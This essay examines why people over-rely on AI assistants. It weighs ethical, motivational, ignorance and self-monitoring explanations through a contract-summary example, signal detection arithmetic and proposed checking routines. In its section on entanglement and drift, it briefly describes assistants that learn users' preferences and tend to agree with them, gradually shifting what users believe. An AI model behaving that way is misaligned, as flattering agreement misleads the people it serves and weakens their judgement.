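# Overreliance on AI assistants as a failure to regulate one's own thinking

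## What overreliance is and four explanations of it

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and does written work on request in ordinary language. Its wrong answers read much like its right ones, and people often accept wrong answers that they had the knowledge and time to catch. Researchers call this overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that an assistant had made up. In 1997, the psychologists Parasuraman and Riley had already described the problem for automated machinery in general, contrasting misuse, relying on a machine too much, with disuse, relying on it too little.

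There are four competing explanations of why people over-rely on AI assistants. On the ethical account, they breach a duty or fall short in honesty or intellectual virtue. On the motivational account, they could check the AI's answers but don't care enough to make the effort. On the ignorance account, they don't know how AI works or where it fails. On the regulation account, they lose track of their own thinking, or have no working procedure for noticing when they have stopped thinking and need to check. "Regulation" here means a person's control of their own thinking, not legal regulation.

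### Overreliance and its neighbours

Under the usual definition, which Ibrahim and colleagues adopt, a person over-relies on a system by accepting a wrong output or by delegating to the system when they should not. A programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole does the first. A student who has an assistant write an essay meant to teach her to write does the second, even if the essay is flawless. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for people who build AI products, also counts incomplete outputs as wrong, which is important for summaries.

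Overreliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. The two often go together, but Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Deadlines and workload can lead people to rely on a tool they don't trust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor measure of overreliance.

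Some definitions also include a cause. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as typically unintentional, and as the product of misaligned trust or expectations. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, lists excessive trust, simple error and a wish to avoid responsibility as possible causes. It is better to leave causes out of the definition. If overreliance were unintentional by definition, a person who knowingly skipped a check would not count as over-relying, and the definition would rule out much of the ethical and motivational accounts before anyone had looked at the evidence.

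Overreliance also differs from heavy use. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* that one person may use AI constantly but critically, while another uses it twice a year and hands over all the thinking both times. Ibrahim and colleagues use a separate word, overdependence, for the long-term habit of substituting a machine's processes for one's own judgement and learning. Someone can carelessly accept a single AI answer without having that habit.

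Cognitive offloading is a still broader concept. It means handing part of a mental task to something outside one's head. Risko and Gilbert's standard definition refers to physical actions that reduce a task's mental demands. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, give everyday examples such as counting on one's fingers, setting a reminder or writing a note. Generative AI extends the idea, since a person can now offload reasoning and evaluation as well as memory and arithmetic. Offloading is not bad in itself. *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale* argues that much depends on which function the person delegates, how much of it, and whether they keep monitoring the work. Zhu and colleagues distinguish dependent offloading, in which the AI's thinking replaces the user's, from autonomous offloading, in which the user treats the output as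 a scaffold and still does the evaluating. Even dependent offloading is not automatically overreliance. For example, it is usually reasonable to let an assistant sort a list of addresses and stop thinking about the list.

### Judging reliance without hindsight

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) rejects what it calls the outcome-graded standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the AI turns out to be right and inappropriate if it turns out to be wrong. Nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known, and identical conduct can count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in another. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, and one of them defaults. By this standard, a lender who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, even though nobody could have told the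 two cases apart.

Their alternative is strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should defer to the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would, and not otherwise. If a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure. Following it is still the right decision on the one occasion in 100,000 when it errs, so a bad outcome does not prove that the reliance was bad.

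By the same reasoning, a good outcome does not show that reliance was appropriate. An office worker who forwards ten sound AI summaries unread behaves no differently when she forwards an eleventh that is faulty. Raees and Papangelis go further and do not count blanket acceptance as appropriate even when the system is highly accurate, because the user is merely complying. They follow a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Fok and Weld, by contrast, hold that a good enough track record can justify deferring without examining the particular case. Their position seems more reasonable when a tool has a known and excellent record on the task, but it is less convincing when the record is unknown or varies from one task to the next. They give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate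 but errs on snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there.

How often a person relies on an AI is also separate from how well they choose when to rely on it. Suppose an assistant gets eight answers in ten right, and two clerks each accept eight of the ten. One clerk rejects the two wrong answers, while the other rejects two right answers and accepts both wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the two using three scores. *R* is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker, *B* is the score of the actual person, and *Rᵐ* is the best score possible for someone who relies on the AI exactly as often as that person does but picks the occasions perfectly. The gap between *R* and *Rᵐ* is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and the gap between *Rᵐ* and *B* is the loss from relying on it at the wrong times.

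It is also hard to score a single decision when the AI recommends a wrong answer that the person would have given anyway. Raees and Papangelis show that the traditional scoring counts this as overreliance. A newer scheme does not score any case in which the person's first answer already matched the advice, because researchers cannot tell from such agreement whether the advice influenced the person. This is one reason many experimenters ask for an answer before they show the AI's.

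The ordinary definition of overreliance therefore works well for counting accepted errors but poorly for judging the people who accepted them. The four accounts are competing explanations of a narrower set of cases, in which the output was wrong and the person had both a reason and a way to find that out.

### Monitoring, control and procedures

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Psychologists divide it into monitoring and control. People monitor their thinking when they judge how sure they are, whether they have understood something, or whether they are ready to act. They control it when they act on those judgements. *Metareasoning* (Ball and Richardson, 2025), a survey of research on how people supervise their own reasoning, describes control as carrying on when things go well, changing strategy when they go badly, and stopping when the answer is good enough or the effort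 is hopeless. For example, readers are monitoring when they reach the bottom of a page and realise they have taken nothing in, and they exercise control when they go back to the top.

Either part can fail without the other. The reader may never notice the lapse, or may notice it and turn the page regardless.

A monitoring procedure is a reusable rule that ties a cue to a check, such as "if I cannot restate the reason, I verify before acting". "Always be careful with AI" is not a monitoring procedure because it has no cue for when to act. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes several procedures for chatbot users. In one, if an answer feels unusually smooth and the user feels very confident, the user asks for the strongest counterargument. In another, a user who keeps rephrasing the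 same question pauses or widens the inquiry.

Psychologists call rules like this implementation intentions, or if-then plans. *The Best Laid Plans*, a paper on such plans, explains that they help a person start the intended action when the cue appears, rather than making the person want the goal more. Someone can therefore have plenty of motivation and still lack a procedure, which helps tell the explanations apart. *Mindware*, an article on everyday critical thinking, uses the term "mindware gap" for missing rules, knowledge, procedures or strategies that a task requires. A person may not notice that they lack a procedure for monitoring, though most people who cannot do integral calculus know that they cannot.

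### One contract summary, four diagnoses

An employee in a purchasing department has an afternoon to tell her manager the main terms of a forty-page supply contract. She gives the contract to an AI assistant, reads its one-page summary, finds it clear and forwards it. The summary omits a clause that renews the contract for three years unless the company cancels ninety days ahead, and the company misses the deadline.

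The law firm Barclay Damon describes a similar hypothetical mistake in *When AI Gets It Wrong*, in which an AI summary presents a promise to cover losses as mutual when only one side has made it. Anyone who compared that summary with the clause would see the false sentence. An omission is harder to catch because every sentence in the summary may be true. *OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on AI summaries of hospital records, divides identifying an omission into two judgements, whether a piece of the source belongs in the summary and whether its content appears there. The employee could make neither judgement from the summary alone, but she had the contract, and a few minutes reading its headings would have led her to the one on renewal. Her case counts as overreliance both because of the outcome and because any sensible strategy would have included that check.

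The ethical diagnosis is that she shirked a duty. Her manager assumed the page was her work, and she let it pass as hers without having earned the right to. Lawyers have a written version of this duty. LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) describes an American Bar Association opinion that forbids them to rely on AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task.

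Another explanation is that she knew she should look and could have, but did not care enough to do it. Psychologists call this cognitive miserliness. *Slower is not always better*, a paper on a well-known reasoning test, describes it as an unwillingness to go beyond one's first easy response and put in the effort a problem needs. The choice may even have been shrewd for her, if the reading would have taken an hour and someone else would have had to deal with any trouble.

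A third possibility is that she did not know that such tools omit things, and assumed the summary contained everything important in the contract. Had she known, she would have read the contract herself. Microsoft's guide advises product builders to make sure users understand that AI-generated summaries may be incorrect or incomplete.

The regulation account fits a different employee. She knows that summaries can leave things out, cares about the meeting and would readily agree that she owes it to her manager to check the summary. But the summary was so clear that she felt she understood the contract. She never asked herself what she thought the company was agreeing to, and nothing prompted her to notice that she had formed no view. She also had few half-finished thoughts of her own to monitor, because she had not sifted through the material herself. *Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge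 innovation quality in human–AI collaboration* proposes this last mechanism.

Asking her which explanation is correct would not tell us much. She may not know, and "I didn't know it could do that" is more comfortable to tell a manager than "I couldn't be bothered". But the explanations make different predictions about what would have changed her behaviour.

| Account | What is missing | Remedy it implies | Result that would count against it |
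|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Respect for a duty to check, or honesty about not having checked | Professional rules, clear personal responsibility, sanctions | People who sincerely accept the duty let through as many wrong outputs as people who do not |
| Motivational | A strong enough reason to spend the effort | Higher rewards or penalties, or cheaper checking | People with much to gain and time to check still accept most wrong outputs |
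| Ignorance | Knowledge of how AI works and where it fails | Teaching, warnings, plain statements of a tool's limits | People who can describe the tool's typical failures accept wrong outputs as often as people who cannot |
| Regulation | An accurate judgement of one's own thinking, action on that judgement, or a procedure for either | Monitoring procedures, or interfaces that make users think before they see or accept an answer | Higher stakes alone remove the problem, or people who monitor well and follow a procedure accept just as many wrong outputs |

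The accounts are not mutually exclusive, and several could each explain some of the cases. The ethical account contains two easily confused claims, that the employee is to blame and that a weak sense of duty caused what she did. Only the causal claim competes with the other three accounts, because she could be to blame for an error caused by ignorance if she ought to have learned how the tool works.

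A remedy can also work without showing what caused the problem. If a warning beside the summary helps the employee, it might have taught her something new, which would favour the ignorance account, or reminded her at the right moment of something she already knew, which would favour the regulation account. The cause can be just as unclear when people know a strategy but don't use it, which educational psychologists call a production deficiency. *Knowledge vs. Action*, a paper on students' study strategies, distinguishes two reasons for this. The strategy may seem like too much work, or the student may not see that it applies in the situation. Rewards might help with the first problem, but they would do little for a student who does not see that the strategy applies.

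The regulation account risks becoming too easy to confirm. Its defenders could describe any unchecked answer as a failure of control, even when an employee knew she should check the answer against the contract and didn't bother. If a larger bonus would have made her check, her case supports the motivational account instead. To be testable, the regulation account needs evidence about monitoring that does not come from the failure to check, such as how confident people say they are before they learn whether they were right.

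## The argument that users lack procedures for monitoring their reasoning

The theory behind the regulation account comes from research on memory. Psychologists tried to explain how students preparing for a test decide that they have learned something and can stop studying. Others later extended this explanation to reasoning and, most recently, to conversations with AI assistants.

### Two levels of thinking

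Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into two levels. The object level carries out a task, such as memorising a list or recalling a name, and the meta level holds a running model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which can start, continue or end an activity. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it. Control brings back no information by itself, so someone who has stopped monitoring has no information to guide it.

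Nelson and Narens model a student's exam preparation as a loop. The student sets a standard for how well she needs to know each item, studies an item, and judges how well she knows it. If it meets her standard, she moves on. Otherwise she gives the item more time, picks a method from what they call her "metacognitive library of strategies", and judges again. The loop can go wrong even when her standard is high, because she may overestimate what she knows or have no strategy that suits the task.

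Nelson and Leonesio had already found that this judgement can be far from accurate. They told college students to study each item for as long as they liked, until they were sure they would get it right on a later test. The students recalled 49% of the items. Low motivation could explain this result, and Nelson and Narens wrote that its role needed more study. But they also suspected a monitoring error, because people who have just studied an item can still recall it from short-term memory and may mistake this for lasting knowledge. Preliminary results suggested that people judge more accurately after a brief delay. Someone who has just read a clear one-page summary of a contract could similarly misjudge how well she understands the contract.

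### The feeling that ends a line of thought

Ackerman and Thompson (2017) applied the two-level model to reasoning and problem solving in *Meta-Reasoning*. They argue that people monitor their reasoning through feelings of certainty and uncertainty, which arise in the background much as a thermostat registers a room's temperature. People who feel sure of an answer act on it, while those who feel unsure hesitate, look for more information or try another approach. In *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*, Ackerman summarizes the principle as "monitoring drives control".

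For quick answers, the important feeling is the feeling of rightness, which is how right the first answer that comes to mind feels. For example, in a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although most are able to work out the correct answer, 5 cents. In experiments on this feeling, people give their first answer, rate how right it feels, and then have a chance to reconsider. People with a strong feeling of rightness spend little time reconsidering and rarely change their answer, while people with a weak one take longer and change it more often.

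According to Ackerman and Thompson, the feeling that an answer is right comes from cues that only partly match accuracy. The most pervasive cue is fluency, the ease with which an answer comes. Answers that come quickly feel right whether or not they are. Similarly, people judge the scrambled word HIWEN, which they can pronounce, to be easier to solve than HNWEI, although HIWEN is harder. They usually don't know where such feelings come from.

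In one experiment that Ackerman and Thompson describe, people saw a problem, such as an anagram or an equation, followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted both correct and incorrect solutions more often when the solution appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when it appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds. Of the experiments in their review, this one most resembles using an AI assistant, because participants judged solutions they hadn't produced themselves. The resemblance is still weak, because an assistant takes much longer than 50 milliseconds to summarize a contract, and none of the experiments involved AI.

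People's feelings about whether their answers are right are somewhat informative. People feel less sure of their answers to problems that bring two conflicting answers to mind, and those problems really are harder. They also report a stronger sense of having made an error after getting the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong than after getting it right. The regulation account therefore requires only that AI answers weaken a signal that normally works to some degree.

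Ackerman and Thompson also allow for other explanations. A person may stop at 10 cents because it feels so right that she sees no point in going on, or because she doubts it but finds it good enough. People lower their standards as they spend longer on a problem, and some give answers they are only 20% sure of even when they could say "I don't know". The person may also not care enough about the right answer to make the effort, which is the motivational account.

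### What a fluent answer changes

Suppose the employee in the purchasing department has to read the forty-page contract without an assistant. Some clauses are hard to follow and two seem to contradict each other, so she feels unsure, slows down and rereads. She may find the renewal clause this way, and if she runs out of time, she at least knows which pages she skimmed.

With the assistant, she asks for the main terms. The assistant does the selecting and comparing, so she has no struggle of her own to notice. Within seconds she has a tidy summary that is easy to read, and the ease gives her a feeling of rightness. The ease comes from the summary's prose, but she takes it as a sign that she understands the contract. Her confidence now meets her standard for sending something to her manager, so she stops. She never considers checking the summary because she never feels the doubt that would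 prompt her to. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay by Stein that also credits three AI tools as co-authors, describes this last step well: "Nothing feels wrong, so nothing triggers review."

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* that an assistant expresses guesses, inferences and remembered facts with the same surface confidence, so readers can't tell them apart. They call the result "not a failure of knowledge but a failure of epistemic awareness", which distinguishes their view from the ignorance account. An earlier paper in the same series, *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025), links the problem to fast, intuitive thinking, which fluent wording can trigger before slower thinking begins. It includes three case studies of conversations in which a misunderstanding escalated, which illustrate the sequence but can't show how common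 it is.

Forshaw, in *The Metacognition Paradox*, describes a wider loss of the conditions that lead people to examine their own thinking. People are more likely to do so when something prompts them and they have set aside time. They also need to recognise that the situation calls for it, and emotions such as confusion and frustration help them see how their thinking is going. An assistant that delivers a finished answer at once removes the pause, and with it most of the uncertainty and confusion. Users meanwhile have more to examine, since they must judge the AI's reasoning as well as their own, which Forshaw calls "double metacognition".

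This argument depends on how assistants currently behave. An assistant that marked its least certain claims would restore some of the missing difficulty for users, and Forshaw recommends designing assistants to do this.

### Entanglement and drift

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues focus on the effects of weeks and months of use more than on single answers. They call the sustained, two-way influence between a person and a system that adapts to her "entanglement". Her existing beliefs shape the questions she asks. The assistant picks up her preferences and tends to agree with her, and she leaves more of the effort to it. As the conversations get smoother, she asks a narrower range of questions, and her confidence can rise even though she has learned nothing new.

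Drift is the gradual, often unnoticed change that follows. Cognitive drift affects what a person believes and how much evidence she wants before accepting something. Behavioural drift affects what she does, including which tasks she delegates and how often she verifies the results. In one example, a person starts by exploring arguments with an AI system and ends up publicly sharing its political claims without verifying them. Relatives who never use the system may then lower their own standards of evidence to match.

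In Nelson and Narens's terms, drift can change the user's standard even if her monitoring is as good as ever. In June, she may accept an answer that she would have checked against the source in January. But checking less is reasonable when the assistant has an excellent record on the task, and Lopez-Lopez and colleagues agree that drift is not inherently harmful. They worry about changes that users don't notice and that greater reliability doesn't justify.

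They offer entanglement and drift as conjectures and call for studies that follow the same users over time, because a one-time survey will often miss a slow change.

### The argument in seven steps

None of these authors makes the whole argument. Put together from their separate claims, it runs as follows.

1. People decide whether to go on thinking by how sure they feel. Nelson and Narens supply the two-level model, and Ackerman and Thompson apply it to reasoning.
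2. How sure they feel depends on cues such as ease, which match accuracy only in part. This also comes from Ackerman and Thompson.
3. AI assistants write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so their wrong answers set off little doubt. Rosenbacke and colleagues and Forshaw both argue for this.
4. With repeated use, people's standards for checking can slip without their noticing, as Lopez-Lopez and colleagues conjecture.
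5. A person who feels no doubt can still catch an error if she has a rule that starts a check on some other cue. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose such rules.
6. Many users have no such rule, or don't apply it when they need it. Forshaw comes closest to saying so, noting that learners rarely monitor themselves spontaneously unless they already have a strategy for it.
7. Therefore, many of the errors that users accept get through because the users lack a working procedure.

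Experiments that did not involve AI support the claims about feelings of certainty and the cues behind them. These authors extend those findings to AI when they argue that wrong AI answers raise little doubt, but they did not test that claim or their proposals about drift and the value of checking rules. Other researchers have since given users procedures and measured the results.

The claim that many users have no rule for monitoring their reasoning has the least support, because none of these authors counted how many users have one. *Knowing Ourselves Together*, a paper on the cultural origins of metacognition, gives a reason to expect that many don't. It argues that explicit metacognition comes mostly from cultural learning, in which people learn from others what those others already know. For example, people learn to add up a column of figures twice, or to get a second quote from another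 builder, because somebody showed them. Chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, which leaves little time for similar habits to develop and spread. A survey would still be needed to show that the habits are missing.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that users would follow a rule if they had one. Critics object that regulation already includes motivation, because following a rule takes effort.

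### Three ways to lack a procedure

Suppose three people miss the renewal clause. Ana has never heard of comparing an AI summary with the headings of the original document, or thought of it herself. Ben learned to do this on a training course and still knows how, but he doesn't think of it when the summary arrives on a busy afternoon. Carla does think to check, so she rereads the summary carefully for anything odd, finds nothing and forwards it. Her check could not have worked, because nothing in the summary shows that the clause was left out.

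All three lack a working procedure, but they need different help. Ana needs someone to teach her the rule, Ben needs a reminder at the right moment, and Carla needs a better check. If a course taught the rule and Ben's behaviour did not change, that would not show that procedures are useless.

Developmental psychologists drew similar distinctions in the 1960s, when John Flavell was studying why young children remember less than older ones. *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation* (Brown and DeLoache, 1977) explains the terms he introduced. A child has a production deficiency if she doesn't use a suitable memory strategy, such as repeating the items to herself, until someone trains her to, and then remembers more. She has a mediational deficiency if she uses the strategy but it doesn't help. Ben clearly has a production deficiency. Carla's problem resembles a mediational deficiency, although the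 fault lies in the check she chose.

Ana is harder to classify. She too would improve with training, so an experiment that only trained people and measured their improvement would group her with Ben. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask before the training what each of them knew, or give them a reminder without any instruction, which would help Ben but not Ana.

Brown and DeLoache thought self-regulation was the best candidate for the most fundamental difference between experienced people and novices. But they sharply criticized the experiments of their day for recording whether children used a strategy and not what children who didn't use it did instead. Studies of AI use can have the same weakness. A log may show that an employee never opened the contract an AI had summarized, but not whether she forgot to, felt no doubt, or had decided that this kind of summary was safe.

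The memory research also gives reason for caution before concluding that people lack a strategy. In *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, Elliott and colleagues (2021) repeated one of the classic studies in several laboratories. The youngest children in the original study seldom talked to themselves while trying to remember pictures, but substantial proportions of five- and six-year-olds in the replication did so at least sometimes.

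### Rules for users and prompts from software

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues want to give users simple routines that they can reuse with any assistant. They identify four moments when a routine could help, which they call metacognitive intervention points, and suggest a cue and a response for each.

| Intervention point | Cue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to use the AI | The task could have real consequences | Decide whether the AI is serving as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and plan to consult an independent source |
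| Judging an answer | The answer feels unusually smooth, or the user feels very confident | Ask for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in another style, and compare one's reactions |
| Noticing drift over days or weeks | The user keeps rephrasing one question, or a weekly review is due | Pause, or ask for alternatives, edge cases and reasons why the current framing might mislead |
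| Acting on the result | The user is about to act, especially when the stakes are more than trivial | Make one independent check in proportion to the stakes, and for major decisions wait or take a second look |

Some of these cues are harder to notice than others. Starting a task and pressing "send" are events that a person can recognise whatever state her thinking is in. To notice that an answer feels unusually smooth, she has to monitor herself when, on this theory, her monitoring is weakest. Rules tied to events therefore look more dependable. In the contract case, a rule to compare headings before forwarding any summary would have worked even though the employee felt no doubt. However, someone who sends forty messages a day may soon stop noticing the cue.

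Schulz and Speck (2026), in *Conceptualising Reflective Use*, add a stage after the work, when users review what went well and change their approach for next time. They drew on interviews with three experts and a discussion among four more. One expert called AI literacy "necessary but not sufficient", and the group agreed that people learn when to rely on AI more through practice than through instruction. These views are informed opinion and are not yet based on measurements of users.

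In *From Consumption to Reflection*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose building reflection into the interaction so that users don't have to remember to do it. Software between the user and the model would detect warning signs, such as a fluent answer with little evidence or quick agreement on one interpretation with no alternatives. It would then start a loop called "the Architect's Pen", introduced in *Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). The user states what she is trying to find out, the model puts together an answer, and the user looks for gaps and contradictions in it. If the employee had begun by asking for every date by which the company had to act, the ninety-day deadline would have been much harder to leave out.

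For decisions with high stakes, the software would go through five steps:

1. It asks whether the user is judging under stress or time pressure, or just wants a quick answer.
2. It asks what evidence would prove the interpretation wrong.
3. It suggests waiting fifteen minutes, or until the next day, to see whether the judgement changes.
4. It asks the user to consider how the reasoning would stand up to a colleague's review.
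5. It has the user record the expected outcome and compare it with what happened after thirty days.

Casual users would see at most a light cue, such as an alternative viewpoint. In fields like medicine and law, the software would also keep a timestamped record of the question, the answer, the reflection and the final decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to turn reflection "from a moral aspiration into a practical, repeatable, auditable process". The proposal is an alternative to urging people to be more responsible, but the imagined colleague and the permanent record both work by making people feel accountable, which a defender of the ethical account would also recommend.

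A prompt of this kind would suit Ben, who knows what to do but doesn't think to do it. Its success would depend on whether the software could recognise the right moment, and Rosenbacke and colleagues say that researchers still have to develop methods for detecting drift. They also expect some users to bypass the questions. Forshaw warns that if prompts become predictable, users may come to dismiss them as obstacles.

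Both the user rules and the software are proposals. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues ask for experiments on their interventions, and Rosenbacke and colleagues say their framework still needs large-scale testing in each field where people might use it.

### Doubting more and doubting better

An invented example illustrates how the regulation and motivational accounts differ. An AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. A user who checks 20 answers at random catches 4 errors on average. If a bonus persuades her to check 40, she catches 8 on average.

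A second user checks only the answers she doubts. She doubts 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, so she also makes 20 checks, but she catches 12 errors. The random checker would need 60 checks to catch as many.

The second user has greater sensitivity, meaning that her doubts are better at separating wrong answers from right ones. Psychologists often measure this with a formula from signal detection theory, which deals with how well people tell a signal from noise:

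d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate here is the share of wrong answers that a user doubts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that she doubts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, which is 0 for a proportion of 0.5, positive above that and negative below it. The second user's hit rate is 12 out of 20, or 0.6, and her false-alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 0.1. Her d' is therefore z(0.6) − z(0.1) = 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. If we treat the random checker's picks as her doubts, her two rates are both 0.2, so her d' is 0. When she doubles her effort, both rates rise to 0.4 and her d' is still 0.

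Sensitivity is separate from a general readiness to doubt. Suppose the second user decides to be more suspicious and now flags 16 wrong answers and 20 right ones. She catches four more errors but makes 36 checks instead of 20, and her sensitivity (d') is still about 1.5.

| User | Checks | Errors caught | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks at random | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
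| Checks at random, twice the effort | 40 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Follows her doubts | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Follows her doubts, more suspicious | 36 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

Calibration is different from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, 80 of which are right, is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which ones to check. Training can improve one quality without the other. Ackerman and Thompson describe a study in which teaching university students to solve difficult logic problems reduced their overconfidence but did not make them any better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A warning that AI makes mistakes could similarly make users less confident in every answer without showing them where the errors are.

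Effort can still matter in this example. A random checker who checks all 100 answers catches all 20 errors, which is sensible when checks are quick and errors would do serious harm. Effort may also improve sensitivity, if people who care more read more closely and notice more. Good monitoring is also not enough by itself. If the second user acts on only half of her doubts, she catches about 6 errors instead of 12. She also catches about 6 if she acts on all of them but her checks find only half of the errors. Such ineffective checks may be common, because many people use AI for work they don't know well enough to check, which is Stein's main worry.

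Sensitivity also helps in judging the rules themselves. If all 100 answers read smoothly, a rule to question smooth answers flags all of them, so it doesn't help users choose which to check. A rule to check whenever the stakes are high may be no better at picking out wrong answers, but it directs checks to where a missed error would do the most harm.

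## The case for blaming ethics, motivation or ignorance

People who complain about careless AI use tend to say that users are dishonest, lazy or ignorant of the technology, and rarely mention whether users monitor their own thinking. Philosophers, economists and educators have turned these complaints into serious arguments.

### Duties and vices

Most people would say that a student who hands in a chatbot's essay as her own is cheating. In *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, Aylsworth and Castro (2024) agree that cheating is wrong, but they don't think this settles whether students should use chatbots to write their essays, because instructors decide what counts as cheating and some now allow chatbots. They also think that anyone who objects that the student will lose an ability has to explain why that ability matters, since new technology often makes old abilities useless. Few people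 regret that they can't churn butter, and drivers with satellite navigation don't need to memorise 25,000 streets as London's taxi drivers do.

Aylsworth and Castro base their own explanation on Kant, who held that people must respect "humanity", the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends, in themselves as well as in others. They argue that nobody can consistently deny the value of this capacity, because anyone who weighs reasons for denying it is already relying on it. People therefore have a duty to develop the abilities it depends on, such as judging arguments and examining their own values. In Kant's terms the duty is imperfect, so they must adopt the goal but have some freedom over when and how to pursue it.

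That freedom has limits. Aylsworth and Castro borrow the philosopher David Velleman's example of someone who swims two mornings a week and wakes up one day not feeling like it. The pool is open and she has nothing better to do. If she treats her mood as reason enough to stay in bed, she was never committed to swimming. They see a humanities essay the same way. It gives a student a rare chance to practise reasoning about what is worth wanting, with comments from an expert. A student who passes it up for no good reason has not really adopted the goal.

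The argument covers only abilities central to running one's own life. Aylsworth and Castro do not object to machines correcting spelling or planning routes. A student who has an AI write a flawless essay can therefore breach the duty, but the purchasing employee who forwards a faulty contract summary probably does not.

If the employee did something wrong, she wronged other people. In *Speaking Machine* (2026), Lanzing, Nys and Smits analyse claiming authorship of AI work as a breach of the duty not to lie, a perfect duty that leaves no freedom about when to comply. *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, a reply to Aylsworth and Castro, also focuses on other people and applies Kant's ban on treating them as mere means. Professional responsibility raises the same concern in the workplace. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) point out that workers in medicine,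 finance and law used to carry out a task and answer for the result, whereas now they still answer for it even when an AI carries out the task. A manager who receives a signed page relies on the worker being answerable for it, because she can't tell from the page whether anyone checked it.

These arguments concern what people owe, but don't explain why they fall short. Cassam (2016) offers an explanation in *Vice Epistemology*. He defines intellectual character vices as traits that "impede effective and responsible inquiry", and imagines a man called Oliver who believes that explosives brought down the World Trade Center. Oliver has reasons, but they are so bad that they don't explain much. Calling him gullible and careless explains more, because these traits make bad reasons look good to him. Cassam quotes the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's list of vices, which includes negligence, carelessness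 and lack of thoroughness. Any of these could describe someone who forwards an unchecked summary.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this approach to chatbots and treats the desire for knowledge as central. Yet it recommends remedies that don't depend on users becoming more virtuous, namely legislation, rules within organisations, and models that steer people towards using them better.

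Defenders of the regulation account can accept all of these duties, but reply that a duty doesn't specify when to act on it. This is clearest with an imperfect duty, which requires doing something only sometimes and to some extent. A person who fully accepts such a duty still has to notice when to act. An essay from the University of Cape Town, *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025), defends the duty to develop one's faculties but adds that polished instant answers discourage questioning, and asks whether designers should share the responsibility.

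Explaining overreliance by character has a different weakness. A careless person should be careless fairly consistently, but Requarth reports in *Why AI Guidelines Aren't Enough* that Clay Shirky of New York University has seen the same student use AI thoughtfully and lazily within one day. This is a teacher's impression, but it suggests that fixed character is not the only cause. Cassam could answer that a vice need not be a trait, since wishful thinking is also a vice, but something else must then explain when the vice appears. Dolin (2025) also argues in *Against obstructivism* that some immature traits get in the way of knowledge without deserving blame, and so prefers to define vices by their motives. By that definition, an employee who wants to get the contract right but has never learned how to check a summary is not showing a vice.

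### The price of checking

Smith, in *Dear Students*, tells a class that students who break the rules on AI know them, but that whole industries have made handing work to AI so easy that refusing can seem almost irrational. Goetze, in *The Real Reason Why Students Are Using AI to Avoid Learning*, blames a broader failure to cultivate intrinsic motivation and sustained attention, and holds social media largely responsible.

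Long before chatbots, educational psychologists studied students with work-avoidance goals, who aim to get through a task with as little effort as possible. These students used to pick easy courses or skim the reading. An assistant lets them avoid much more work, because it can do the planning and checking as well as the writing.

People who avoid effort are not necessarily lazy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses a framework from behavioural economics in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. They can accept the AI's answer, verify it, or ignore it and do the task alone. The framework may explain why explanations of AI answers failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments, since people gain nothing from following an explanation if it takes as much effort as doing the task. It predicts that explanations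 will reduce overreliance when they make the answer easier to check.

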